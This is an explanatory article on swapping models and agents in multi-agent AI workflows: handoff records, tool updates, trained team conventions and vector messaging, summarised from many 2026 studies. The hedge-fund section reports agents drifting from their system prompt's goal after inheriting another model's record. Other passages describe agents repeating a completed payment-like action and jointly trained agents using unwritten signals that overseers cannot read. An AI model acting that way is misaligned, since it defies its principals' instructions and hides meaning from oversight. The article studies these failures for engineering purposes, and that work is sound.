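An engineer can find a changed default by comparing two versions of the code. A difference in how two organisations use a word is harder to find, because neither may have written its meaning down. Reid and colleagues use the term "semantic divergence" for cases where two agents use the same field names, status flags or units but interpret them differently. A schema doesn't prevent this. Their examples are fields labelled "deadline" and "authorised".

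Suppose the refund shop switches couriers, and the new courier's agent books the return of faulty goods. The shop's agent sends a booking with the deadline "10 December" and the status "authorised". The shop means that the item must reach the warehouse by that date and that the customer has permission to return it. The courier's agent interprets the deadline as the last day for collection and "authorised" as the shop's agreement to pay for transport. The message is valid under both companies' rules, but the item arrives late and the shop receives a bill it didn't expect.

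Such mistakes are difficult to undo because, as Reid and colleagues point out, one organisation can't reverse a commitment that another has already acted on. They recommend that the organisations agree on a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". They also suggest that both agents send a structured acknowledgement of the terms before committing to a transaction, and that the organisations test their agents together.

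If the courier's agent acknowledged the message by repeating "deadline: 10 December", the two messages would match and the misunderstanding would remain. If the agent had to give the collection and arrival dates separately, the misunderstanding would become clear.

A shared vocabulary works only if its definitions get from the contract into each agent's prompt and the model applies them. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may misinterpret what its own organisation has agreed to. A vocabulary that worked with one model might therefore need retesting with the next. Someone also has to check the messages against the definitions, as the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter showed. Reid and colleagues offer a framework for thinking about these risks but don't measure how many misreadings a vocabulary would prevent.

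Earlier designers of agent systems tried something similar with FIPA-ACL, a 2002 standard for agent messages that included a field for naming the vocabulary a message used. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) says this failed because the formal vocabularies were cumbersome and the field was only a label, with no procedure for agents that didn't already share the same vocabulary. Some newer formats specify less. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), agents.json, a format for describing what a service can do, prescribes no shared vocabulary, and agents infer meaning mainly from names and plain-language descriptions.

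### When agents misread an updated tool

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with updated tools when they can read the current descriptions. The study first examined how real servers change, using 9,273 past versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

From these histories they derived 11 kinds of change, such as adding a tool, adding an optional field or rewriting a description. They then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, update the code of 123 servers. In each round it chose and applied one kind of change, with instructions to keep the existing functions working. Another model wrote and ran tests on the result. The agents attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced after three and five rounds of changes. A language model also scored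 how well each agent had completed each task, from 1 to 10, and its rankings agreed fairly closely with those of three human experts.

| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
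| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The three strongest models had almost the same scores on the original servers, so a company testing them there would have had little reason to prefer Opus. Scores for the weakest models of the 12 in the study hardly changed, probably because those models were already failing at most of the work.

Liu and colleagues also found that, in the three strongest models, planning errors (such as skipping a necessary step) and reasoning errors (such as misinterpreting a tool's output) each rose by about 35%. Badly formed calls and unsuitable tool choices did not rise significantly. A check on the format of each call would therefore have missed most of the additional errors.

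One task was to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. With the original server, the agent requested all the trains between the two cities in one call and received full marks. That call was still valid after the update, but the description of the departure field now mentioned another tool that could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes and then searched for trains between just two stations. Its score fell to 5. An agent further down the workflow would have received a list of trains with nothing to indicate that some were missing.

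Rewriting a tool's description lowered scores by 0.81 points on average, and adding a tool lowered them by 0.96, while removing one made little difference. These figures are rough, because when a server had several changes, Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among them, but they are still a reason to test an update that changes only the wording. The agents did worse even though they had the current description, unlike in the GitHub case, where a model had the wrong description for the server that ran its call.

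Part of the decline may come from how the researchers made the tasks. They wrote the tasks for the original servers and kept only those the original tools could solve, so almost any change could make the tools a worse fit. In a further test with 50 real past versions of servers, scores were 4% to 12% lower than on the current versions. Those servers were older than the ones the tasks were written for, which suggests that a mismatch in either direction can do harm.

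Giving GPT-5.4 a memory of earlier work raised its score on the most heavily changed servers from 6.24 to 6.71, recovering about half of what it had lost. Adding planning or self-review separately helped a little less. Liu and colleagues report these results only for the changed servers, so the additions may have made the agent better at the tasks in general without making it less sensitive to change.

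## When a new model continues work that another began

Sometimes a company replaces a model halfway through a task, and the new model has to finish the work. The agent harness from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets users change model providers between turns of a session. The change can also be unplanned. A fallback model may take over during an outage, and Anthropic's *Migration guide* describes a similar fallback for requests that a Claude model declines. In *[Bug] Global LLM Model Selection Overrides All Agents*, a forum thread about Google's coding product Antigravity, a user reports that changing the model in one window also changed it for a task already running in another.

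### Why the new model treats the record as its own

A language model retains nothing between calls, so before each step the harness sends it the record of the task so far, called the trajectory. This contains the instructions, the user's messages, the results of tool calls and the model's earlier replies. Each message has a role label, which is "assistant" for every reply, whichever model wrote it. After a swap, the new model therefore receives another model's replies with the same label as its own.

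Suppose the refund shop's assessor is partway through a claim for four lamps when the harness switches its model. The old model had assumed, without looking up the order, that all four lamps arrived on 3 December, and had stated the date in a one-line reply. The new model would normally have looked up the order. But the record appears to show that it has already dealt with the date, so it accepts 3 December, keeps giving one-line replies and doesn't look up anything else either.

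Models copy their own earlier replies in a similar way. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. When writing the tenth word of a reply, for example, a model gave extra weight to words near the tenth position of its earlier replies. As a conversation grew, the weight on earlier replies rose, while the weight on the user's messages stayed about the same. Language models are good at following worked examples in a prompt, and they seem to treat their earlier replies as examples too.

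Periodically deleting most of the record improved the agents' scores. Across eight tasks, including mazes and web shopping, the small Qwen3-8B model averaged 54.4 with the complete record and 68.9 with periodic deletion. Replacing the deleted part with a summary gave 68.8. Wan and colleagues conclude that summaries help mainly by removing material from the record.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested how models behave when they continue from another model's replies. In a simulated hedge fund, the system prompt told an agent to maximise profit, while other messages pressed it to invest in low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini gradually gave in. The newer models, working alone, held to the profit goal for all 30 steps. The researchers then had them continue for ten more steps from the record of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted.

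Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure before, now kept moving money in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The instruction to maximise profit was still in the prompt, so the other models had not lost any information. Unclear wording partly affected GPT-5-mini, which returned fully only when the prompt said that the whole budget, including stocks it already held, had to be used for that goal.

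### Switching models for the last turn

Even a very short takeover can change the result. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, and another write the last turn. They used nine models from five developers and tried every ordered pair, which makes 72 swaps and nine conversations without a swap. Each ran on 200 episodes from each of two benchmarks:

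- In CoQA, the model reads a passage and answers ten questions about it. The score measures how far the words of the last answer overlap with those of the correct one.
- In Multi-IF, each of three turns adds requirements, such as a keyword or a limit on length. The conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them.

The researchers compared the receiver's score after each swap with its score when it had written the whole conversation itself, so the average difference, Δ, doesn't depend on how good the receiver is in general.

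On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano succeeded 33.3% of the time when it handled the whole conversation and 46.5% when it took over after two turns by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a gain of about 13 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 7.6 points when it took over from GPT-5-nano. On CoQA, swaps changed scores by up to about 4 points in either direction. Of the 72 swaps tested on each benchmark, 16 on CoQA (22%) and 18 on Multi-IF (25%) had a statistically significant effect at the 95% level, compared with about four expected by chance on each.

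The CoQA results are the clearer evidence that a receiver relies too much on the record, because it could still reread the passage. Khraishi and colleagues think that receivers sometimes treat earlier answers as settled, for example about which person a pronoun refers to, and try to stay consistent with them. The Multi-IF results are harder to interpret because the score also depends on how well the sender met the requirements of the first two turns, so part of GPT-5-nano's gain may come from Sonnet's good work in those turns.

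To find out whether the changes follow a pattern, the researchers fitted this formula to the 72 swaps:

Δ = μ + α(sender) + β(receiver)

Here μ is the average change over all swaps. The sender's α is how much better or worse than average receivers do when they take over from that sender. The receiver's β is how well that receiver handles other models' records compared with the other receivers.

For GPT-5-nano followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 on Multi-IF, the published results give μ = +2.0 points, α = −2.6 and β = −4.0. The formula therefore predicts a change of 2.0 − 2.6 − 4.0 = −4.6 points. The actual change was −7.6, so 3.0 points of the loss are specific to this pair. Most predictions were closer, and on swaps left out of the fit, the formula explained 70% of the variance on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF.

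With a formula like this, a company could keep two numbers for each model instead of testing every pair. But the numbers depend on the task. Between the two benchmarks, the models' α values had a correlation of about 0.6, and their β values only about 0.2. The refund shop could learn something from a published α, but it couldn't assume that a model that performs well with other models' records on CoQA would also do so on refund claims.

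Khraishi and colleagues therefore also propose a "handoff regression", a regression test for swaps in the middle of a task. The shop would take saved conversations, cut each one where a swap might happen, and have the candidate model write the next turn. The shop would compare the results with those the candidate produces when it handles the same claims from the start. If the difference is large, the shop can avoid that pair of models or restrict when the swap may happen. The researchers also advise companies to log which model wrote each turn and watch the first turn after a switch.

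They didn't test how many problems this would catch in a working system. Saved conversations also include the customer's replies only to the old model, so if the candidate asks a different question, the shop has no answer to give it.

### Passing coding work up or down

In long tasks, the company can choose how much of the record to pass on. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, compared the options on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that show whether a fix works. They paired a cheaper, weaker model with a more expensive, stronger one from the same developer. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models at one of seven points in each run. The latest point was the step by which the first model, working alone, had finished half of its runs on tasks of similar difficulty.

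The new model always kept the files as its predecessor had edited them. What varied was whether it also received the full record, a summary by either model, or no record. The experiment took 58,000 runs. Its main measure was the share of the quality gap that a swap recovered:

recovery = (swap − weaker model alone) / (stronger model alone − weaker model alone)

A recovery of 0% means the swap did no better than the weaker model alone, and 100% means it did as well as the stronger model alone. For example, Haiku alone solved 60.7% of the tasks that reached a switch, and Opus alone solved 79.2%. When Opus took over with Haiku's full record, it solved 69.2%, a recovery of about 46%.

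| What the new model received besides the edited files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the old model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the new model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No record | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

The stronger models did best without the record, and the weaker models did worst without it. The difference between no record and the full record exceeded the study's statistical uncertainty for both pairs in both directions, although each task ran only once per set-up.

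For the Claude pair, passing on the full record also cost more than twice as much as using Opus alone ($1.61 per task against $0.72). Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's work, and solved 79.2% of the tasks. The main reason for the high cost was the record's length, which made each Opus step 2.2 times as expensive as a step with Haiku's summary. For the GPT pair, passing on the full record cost less than using Sol from the start ($0.36 against $0.47), because Luna is much cheaper than Sol.

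The restart also helps to separate the effects of the two things a stronger model inherits, the earlier model's record and its edits. With the full record, Opus fell 53 percentage points short of complete recovery. Removing the record closed 17 points of that gap. The other 36 points remained even though Opus had seen none of Haiku's reasoning, so most of that loss probably came from Haiku's edits. For the GPT pair, removing the record closed 48 of the 64 missing points, so the bad record hurt Sol more than the bad edits did.

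The record helped when a weaker model took over from a stronger one. Haiku solved 54.6% of its tasks alone, 65.6% with Opus's record and edits, and 60.9% with only the edits. Without the record, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with Opus's summary, and Luna took twice as many, presumably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had already learned.

Ganz and colleagues also tried telling Opus, in one message, that a different model had done the earlier work. Recovery rose only from 48% to 55%, still below the 64% with no record.

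These results depend on the kind of task. In another experiment, where users revealed their requirements a little at a time, Opus recovered 86% of the gap with the full record, while a swap down to Haiku kept only 31%, because the model that took over was the first to see the complete request. In web research, where the record is largely a list of findings, Sol recovered 95.8%, although a restart would still have been cheaper. Both experiments used only full records, so the evidence for dropping the record comes from coding, where the files preserve much of the progress.

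*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. KC and Budathoki had Qwen3.6-27B begin 75 tasks from the same benchmark and interrupted it at up to three points in each, such as just after its first edit or first test result. Three models then took over, with or without the record.

| Model that took over | Solved with the edited files only | Solved with the full record too |
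|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 34.3% | 49.2% |

The full record helped all three models and cut the typical number of actions and tool results after the takeover by more than half. One likely reason is that these models are similar in size to the one they replaced, so following its record was less likely to hold them back. The prompt also presented the record as evidence about earlier work, with an instruction to check it. In Ganz and colleagues' main experiment, the record continued with no mention of the change. Their test of telling Opus about the change suggests that a label helps somewhat but doesn't explain the whole difference.

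### Measuring inherited habits

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence that a new model copies how its predecessor worked. They used series of connected tasks, such as buying six compatible products on one budget, one per session. Other series involved travel planning and web research. They switched models after about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the sessions.

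In the shopping tasks, Qwen3.5-27B made 62.1% of the remaining purchases correctly when it had handled the earlier ones itself. After taking over from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it made 28.7% correctly. The small model improved from 12.9% to 47.5% when it took over from the large one.

Besides habits, earlier mistakes could explain the effect, because a weaker model leaves more of them behind. If the third product is wrong, the fourth may have nothing suitable to match. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the 45 of 150 shopping series in which both models had got the same earlier sessions right and the same ones wrong. The large model's loss shrank from 33.4 points to 14.5, and the small model's gain from 34.6 to 23.5. Earlier mistakes seem to explain a good part of the effect but not all of it. The control isn't perfect, since two wrong purchases can leave different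 amounts of money in the budget.

Next, the researchers measured dozens of features of the agents' behaviour, such as the number of words in a search query or how often the agent mentioned checking something. They call the adoption of a predecessor's patterns behaviour transfer, and calculate it for each feature as follows:

π = (receiver after the swap − receiver alone) / (sender alone − receiver alone)

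A π of 0 means the receiver behaves as it would with its own record, and a π of 1 means it behaves like the sender. Working alone, the large Qwen model used 8.2 words per query and the small one used 3.8. The large model's queries shrank to about 4.5 words when it inherited the small model's record (π = 0.85), and the small model's grew to about 7.9 words after the reverse swap (π = 0.94). With the small model's record, the large model also mentioned checking its work almost exactly as rarely as the small model did (π = 0.99).

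These figures show that the receivers changed their habits. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't prove the new habits caused the lower or higher scores.

To reduce the copying, the researchers tried removing the old model's reasoning from the record, leaving its actions and their results, or replacing each session with a summary. Both reduced behaviour transfer overall. Their effect on performance depended on the direction, as these average scores over the three kinds of task show:

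| Swap | Receiver with its own record | Full record | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B to Qwen 27B | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 4B to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 27B to Qwen 4B | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Qwen 4B | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

A summary keeps the facts of the earlier sessions but removes most of the examples of how to work. That suits a strong model, which has better methods of its own, though it still scores below its usual level because the bad purchases remain. A weak model loses examples that would have helped it. With a summary of the large model's shopping sessions, the small Qwen model went back to short queries (π = −0.17). It may also have lost useful facts, such as a running total the large model worked out in its reasoning. The experiment can't separate the effects of these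 two losses.

Customers can't always choose whether a new model receives the earlier model's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to a model outside its generation, such as Claude Opus 5.5, loses the reasoning Fable produced, though the request still succeeds. A conversation that moves onto Fable 5.2 keeps the earlier model's reasoning.

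This resembles the "reasoning removed" column, where the small Qwen model lost most of what it had gained from its stronger predecessors. Nobody in these studies tested whether a Claude model would lose as much, and no error would alert the customer if it did.

The stronger model can differ from task to task. Gemma 4 31B did slightly better than Qwen3.5-27B at shopping (65.8 against 62.1) but much worse at travel planning (24.8 against 51.8). When Qwen took over travel plans from Gemma, it scored 29.7 with the full record and 51.6 with a summary. A company would have to compare the models on its own task before deciding whether to pass on the full record or a summary.

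For workflows that switch back and forth between a stronger and a weaker model, Choi and colleagues propose summarising the weaker model's sessions only when the stronger model takes over, and always keeping the stronger model's sessions in full. This method beat passing on the full record in all 16 set-ups they tried, and beat summarising both models' sessions in 11 of them. It requires a record of which model wrote each session, which is another reason for the harness to log it.

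### Repeating work that is already complete

When the old model has acted outside the workflow, the new one also needs to know which actions not to repeat. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated order service. GPT-5 began the tasks, and in most of them it had changed a delivery address before the handoff. Six other models then took over, and usually only had to report the state of the order.

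The new models received either the end of the transcript or a structured note of the same length, which listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. In 19 tasks, both the transcript and the note stated that the address change was complete. Six models took over these tasks, giving 114 takeovers with each version. No model repeated the change after receiving the transcript, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus each repeated it once after receiving the note, both in the same task. Qwen also ended without giving the report, the only work left.

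The new model rarely repeated a completed change, doing so in 18 of the 2,316 takeovers with a structured note (about 0.8%). Changing an address twice is harmless, but the refund shop's payer has to send each approved sum exactly once. At the same rate, about eight in every 1,000 takeovers would result in a second payment.

A better note didn't prevent the repeats. The model correctly reported the completed action in 87.3% of takeovers with the note, up from 77.3% with the transcript. But it stayed within the limit of one address change in 95.3% of takeovers with the note, compared with 95.5% with the transcript. A model can correctly report that a job is done and still do it again, so the shop can't rely on the report alone.

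### Misreading, imitation and lost information

In the coding and shopping experiments, a stronger model's record tended to help a weaker successor, and a weaker model's record tended to hold a stronger successor back. Khraishi and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. GPT-5-nano, which had the lowest Multi-IF score of the nine models when working alone, did better when it took over from any of the other eight.

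The studies also do not support a single best format. KC and Budathoki found that the ranking of full records, summaries and structured notes depended on which model took over. In Li and colleagues' tests, structured notes raised five models' average scores but lowered Kimi K2's.

Most of the measured harm doesn't look like misreading in the strict sense. A large model that copies a small model's short search queries is imitating them, not misunderstanding them. Opus also hasn't misread anything when it builds on a bad edit that Haiku meant to make.

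The new model misreads its input when it takes a guess for an established fact, as with the delivery date of the four lamps. The "assistant" label encourages this by making the guess look like the model's own conclusion. This is probably not the main problem, though, because telling Opus about the change of model recovered only 7 of the 52 missing points.

The order and conversation tasks allow a rough comparison between losing information and failing to use it. Li and colleagues counted how often GPT-5.4 met every requirement of a task:

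| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| End of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured note | 52.1% |
| Full record | 57.9% |
| The expected final state, spelled out | 85.3% |

Giving GPT-5.4 the full record instead of only the end of the transcript restores the missing information and adds 13 points. Spelling out the expected state adds another 27, although GPT-5.4 could have worked it out from events in the full record. Some of that 27-point gain probably comes from preventing misreadings, and some may come from helping the model match the wording or format that the test required.

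However, the swap itself doesn't seem to have caused most of these failures. GPT-5, which had begun the tasks, met every requirement in only 53.0% of them when it continued from its own full record. Models evidently have trouble with long records even when they wrote them. The prose summaries did worst partly because the researchers had to cut many of them short. Structured notes still scored higher on average than the complete summaries, but by a smaller margin.

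When a stronger model takes over a claim, the refund shop's simplest safe choice is often to restart the claim, as long as nobody has paid anything yet. Restarting after a payment would be dangerous because the shop can't discard a refund the way it can discard a draft decision. The new model then needs a reliable list of completed actions, but not necessarily the old model's reasoning. If a weaker model takes over, the shop should probably pass on the full record. In either case, a summary could also leave out an instruction that still applies.

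Anthropic now offers version 5.5 of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so every Claude model involved in these swaps is out of date. The GPT-5 models and DeepSeek V3.2 in the last-turn experiment are older than the GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 models in the later experiments. Newer models may resist a bad record better, as GPT-5.1 did in the hedge fund. But Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol were far stronger than the models they replaced and still recovered less than half of the gap with the full record.

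## Replacing a member of a team that was tuned together

Agents that train together can come to rely on signals that nobody wrote down. Suppose the refund shop trains its reader and assessor as a pair, and rewards them only when they handle a claim correctly. The reader might learn to end its summary with "recorded" when a claim looks suspicious and "noted" when it looks routine, and the assessor might learn to check the claims marked "recorded". The two words mean almost the same thing, so a new assessor wouldn't know that "recorded" is a warning.

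### Two conventions that both work

The opposite convention would have worked just as well:

| | Assessor checks "recorded" claims | Assessor checks "noted" claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reader marks suspicious claims "recorded" | All claims handled correctly | All claims handled wrongly |
| Reader marks suspicious claims "noted" | All claims handled wrongly | All claims handled correctly |

If each training run is equally likely to produce either convention, a reader and an assessor from different runs will match half the time. On average, such pairs handle 50% of claims correctly, although each agent scored 100% with the partner it was trained with. Applying the substitution rule can't reveal the mismatch in advance, because the convention isn't in any precondition or postcondition.

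*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes the same effect in a tiny version of the card game Hanabi, where one player sees a hand and uses one of two signals to tell the others which hand it is. Training produced both possible conventions for matching signals to hands, and players with different conventions failed to coordinate.

### The gap in Hanabi

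Researchers first studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. An agent in self-play practises with copies of itself, while cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs.

In the full game of Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with the best method then available, varying only the network design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, and 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

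Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers who pick at random among the nine match one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. They do much better by choosing the tenth lever, the only one they can both single out. Agents trained by self-play never learn to choose it, because two copies that practise together can always agree on a 1-point lever.

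Their method, other-play, looks for strategies that don't depend on an arbitrary choice. It maximises the following average:

average over relabellings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their joint score, and φ swaps labels that make no difference to the game, such as Hanabi's colours. If the colours keep being swapped, the players can't settle on a convention such as "blue means discard". Other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Also training the agents to predict which of their cards were playable raised it to 22.07, with almost no change in the self-play score.

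An outsider has more conventions to miss in a larger team. In three-player Hanabi, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), other-play agents scored 23.98 with the partners they trained with but 17.36 in teams of agents from different training runs.

With newer methods, agents from separate training runs play together almost as well as agents from the same run. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from one such method, which scored 24.48 in self-play and 24.43 in cross-play but only 4.41 with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows a published set of human conventions. (A game counts as zero if the players lose all their lives.) Agents that work well with others trained the same way can therefore still fail with an outsider.

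Chirra and colleagues also had language models write programs that play Hanabi, with and without a plain-language description of the human conventions. The description greatly improved the programs' scores with Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 when it plays with itself:

| Model that wrote the program | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
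| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

But writing conventions down helps only if the partner follows them. When its partners were bots trained on records of human games, Fable's program did slightly worse with the description (18.17) than without it (19.34).

Using more capable models doesn't necessarily prevent this problem. In a cooking game, Chirra and colleagues told models to write programs that would score as highly as possible when playing with copies of themselves. The stronger the model, the more its programs' scores dropped when they had to work with separately written partners. When told to write programs that worked well with unknown partners, stronger models did better. A company that tunes a team only for the team's own results may therefore make its members harder to replace.

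### A new member in a trained team

Training language models as a team can make each one depend on how the others write, even though they can all read one another's English. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, to solve problems by taking turns in a shared conversation. After 20 stages of training, they replaced the smallest model with Qwen3-8B, which is newer and much larger.

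Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, immediately fell by 18.3 percentage points. The paper's main text gives the fall as 18%, but its detailed results show that this means percentage points.

Much of this fall came from differences in format. Qwen2.5 may add a default system prompt where Qwen3 adds none, some Qwen3 set-ups write out their reasoning between special tags, and the two models' tool calls needed a common format. Xie and colleagues corrected these differences one after another, then added a training step that they call alignment:

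| Set-up | Immediate fall (points) | Accuracy after 20 more stages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct swap | 18.3 | 58.2% |
| Same system prompt for all agents | 12.1 | 67.5% |
| Reasoning tags also turned off | 8.7 | 73.1% |
| Tool calls also converted to one format | 6.2 | 76.8% |
| Alignment also added | 2.9 | 85.3% |

The three format corrections removed about two-thirds of the fall. A company could make similar corrections even with a hosted model that it can't retrain.

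For the alignment step, Xie and colleagues took 500 contexts from the old team's conversations and trained the new model to reproduce the replies of the agent it was replacing. They stopped when this measure was small enough:

average over the old agent's messages of Σ log(p_old / p_new) ≤ δ

The sum is over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a message, and p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give each token. If the models always agree, the result is zero. The main experiments set δ to 0.01. The comparison was straightforward because both models divide text into the same tokens, which isn't true of models from different families.

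The strong new model was first trained to imitate the weaker one it replaced, which gave the other two agents a familiar partner. Imitation can pass on habits that hold a strong model back, but further training then let the new model improve on its predecessor. The team ended 27 points higher than after a direct swap.

Xie and colleagues also tried resetting the whole team and training it again with the new member. With the same amount of training after the swap, this team still performed worse than the one with the aligned replacement. It might have caught up with more training, so the result shows that alignment requires less training, but not that it always leads to a better team.

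Retuning the remaining agents has a complication of its own, because each change alters the conversations that the others read. Suppose a company updates n agents in turn, using conversations it recorded before the first update. The second agent trains on material that one update has made out of date, the third on material that two updates have, and so on. The total mismatch grows like this:

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

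The build-up is 3 units for three agents and 28 for eight. Recording new conversations after each update avoids it. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, teams of two small models did almost equally well with old recordings (82.1%) and new ones (83.5%). Teams of eight reached 58.7% with old recordings and 87.9% with new ones.

### Substitutes in teams that never trained together

Many teams consist of ready-made models that share a task and a set of prompts but have never trained together. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced models in such teams on four kinds of task: crafting in a Minecraft-like game, office work, web-style research and programming. Every agent started with GPT-5.4, and they then switched some agents to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, while keeping those agents' roles, prompts and tools the same.

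Most replacements made little difference. Switching one agent typically changed results by about 1 percentage point, averaged over the possible combinations of other replacements, and 46% of these changes were improvements. The main exception was the coder in the programming team, the only agent that could edit the solution. Replacing its model reduced success regardless of how the team communicated. Success at programming also fell as more agents were switched, from 68.25% with one to 57.75% with four.

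In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues tested five substitute models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, in crafting teams that had used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Switching one agent changed success by only a few points, except with the smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, which took almost no useful actions. With three agents switched, teams using Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to their original score, while those using Qwen3 models fell 5 to 6 points below it. The Qwen3 models did about equally well at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger one didn't reduce the risk. The best agents to replace also varied with the substitute, so a company can't assume that test results for one new model will apply to another.

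The effect of replacing an agent can also depend on what the company measures. In a team of medical agents that used GPT-5-mini, switching three agents to a Qwen model raised the score on ethics questions by 4 points and left diagnostic accuracy unchanged. Switching the safety reviewer instead lowered the ethics score by 8 points and diagnostic accuracy by 1 point.

The difference between the 1-point and 18-point effects in the two studies doesn't measure the effect of training together, because the studies used different models and tasks, and format differences explain most of the larger figure. Isolating the effect of joint training would require putting the same substitute into a trained and an untrained version of the same team, which neither study did.

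### Agents that exchange vectors instead of text

Agents in some experimental teams send each other vectors instead of words. Vectors are the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model, and passing them directly saves the time needed to write out a message and read it again. A small trained program, called an interface, converts the sender's vectors into a form the receiver can use.

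Replacement is harder here because the vectors have no public meaning. Any model can make something of an English sentence, but two models may use lists of different lengths and represent the same idea with different numbers. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LatBridge*, tested this with two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The receiver saw only a fixed instruction and the sender's vectors, not the task itself. The researchers then replaced the sender but kept the old interface:

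| Task and receiver | Original sender | New sender, old interface | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen | 12.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Household actions, Qwen | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Household actions, Llama | 19.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After the swap, the receiver did about as badly as if it had received no message at all.

LatBridge puts a third model, the bridge, between the two agents:

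message = output interface(bridge(input interface(sender's vectors)))

The input interface converts the sender's vectors for the bridge, and the output interface converts the bridge's vectors for the receiver. Because the bridge never changes, the company trains only a new input interface if it replaces the sender, and only a new output interface if it replaces the receiver. To let any of ten models send to any other, direct conversion would need 90 interfaces, one for each ordered pair, while a bridge needs only 20. The interfaces are also small, with about 57,000 to 131,000 trainable values for the models in the table.

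With matching interfaces, the small models averaged 14.8% on mathematics and 27.3% on household actions, over eight combinations of sender, bridge and receiver. Replacing a Qwen sender with a Llama one changed accuracy by between −11.2 and +7.0 points. The new sender's messages reached the receiver, but a swap could still reduce the team's accuracy by a third. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged 28.7% on mathematics and 28.0% on household actions.

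Zhu and colleagues also report a faster mode with higher scores, 50.5% and 44.8% for the larger models. Changing the sender doesn't change these scores, because this mode builds the receiver's input from the task prompt without using the sender's vectors. The scores therefore can't show that a receiver understands a new sender, and they suggest that the receiver did better without a sender on these tasks.

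The bridge is now the part that is hard to replace, since a new one could make every stored interface useless. Faults are also harder to trace. An engineer at the refund shop could read the word "recorded" and wonder why it was there, but couldn't do the same with a list of numbers.

### Prompts tuned to one model

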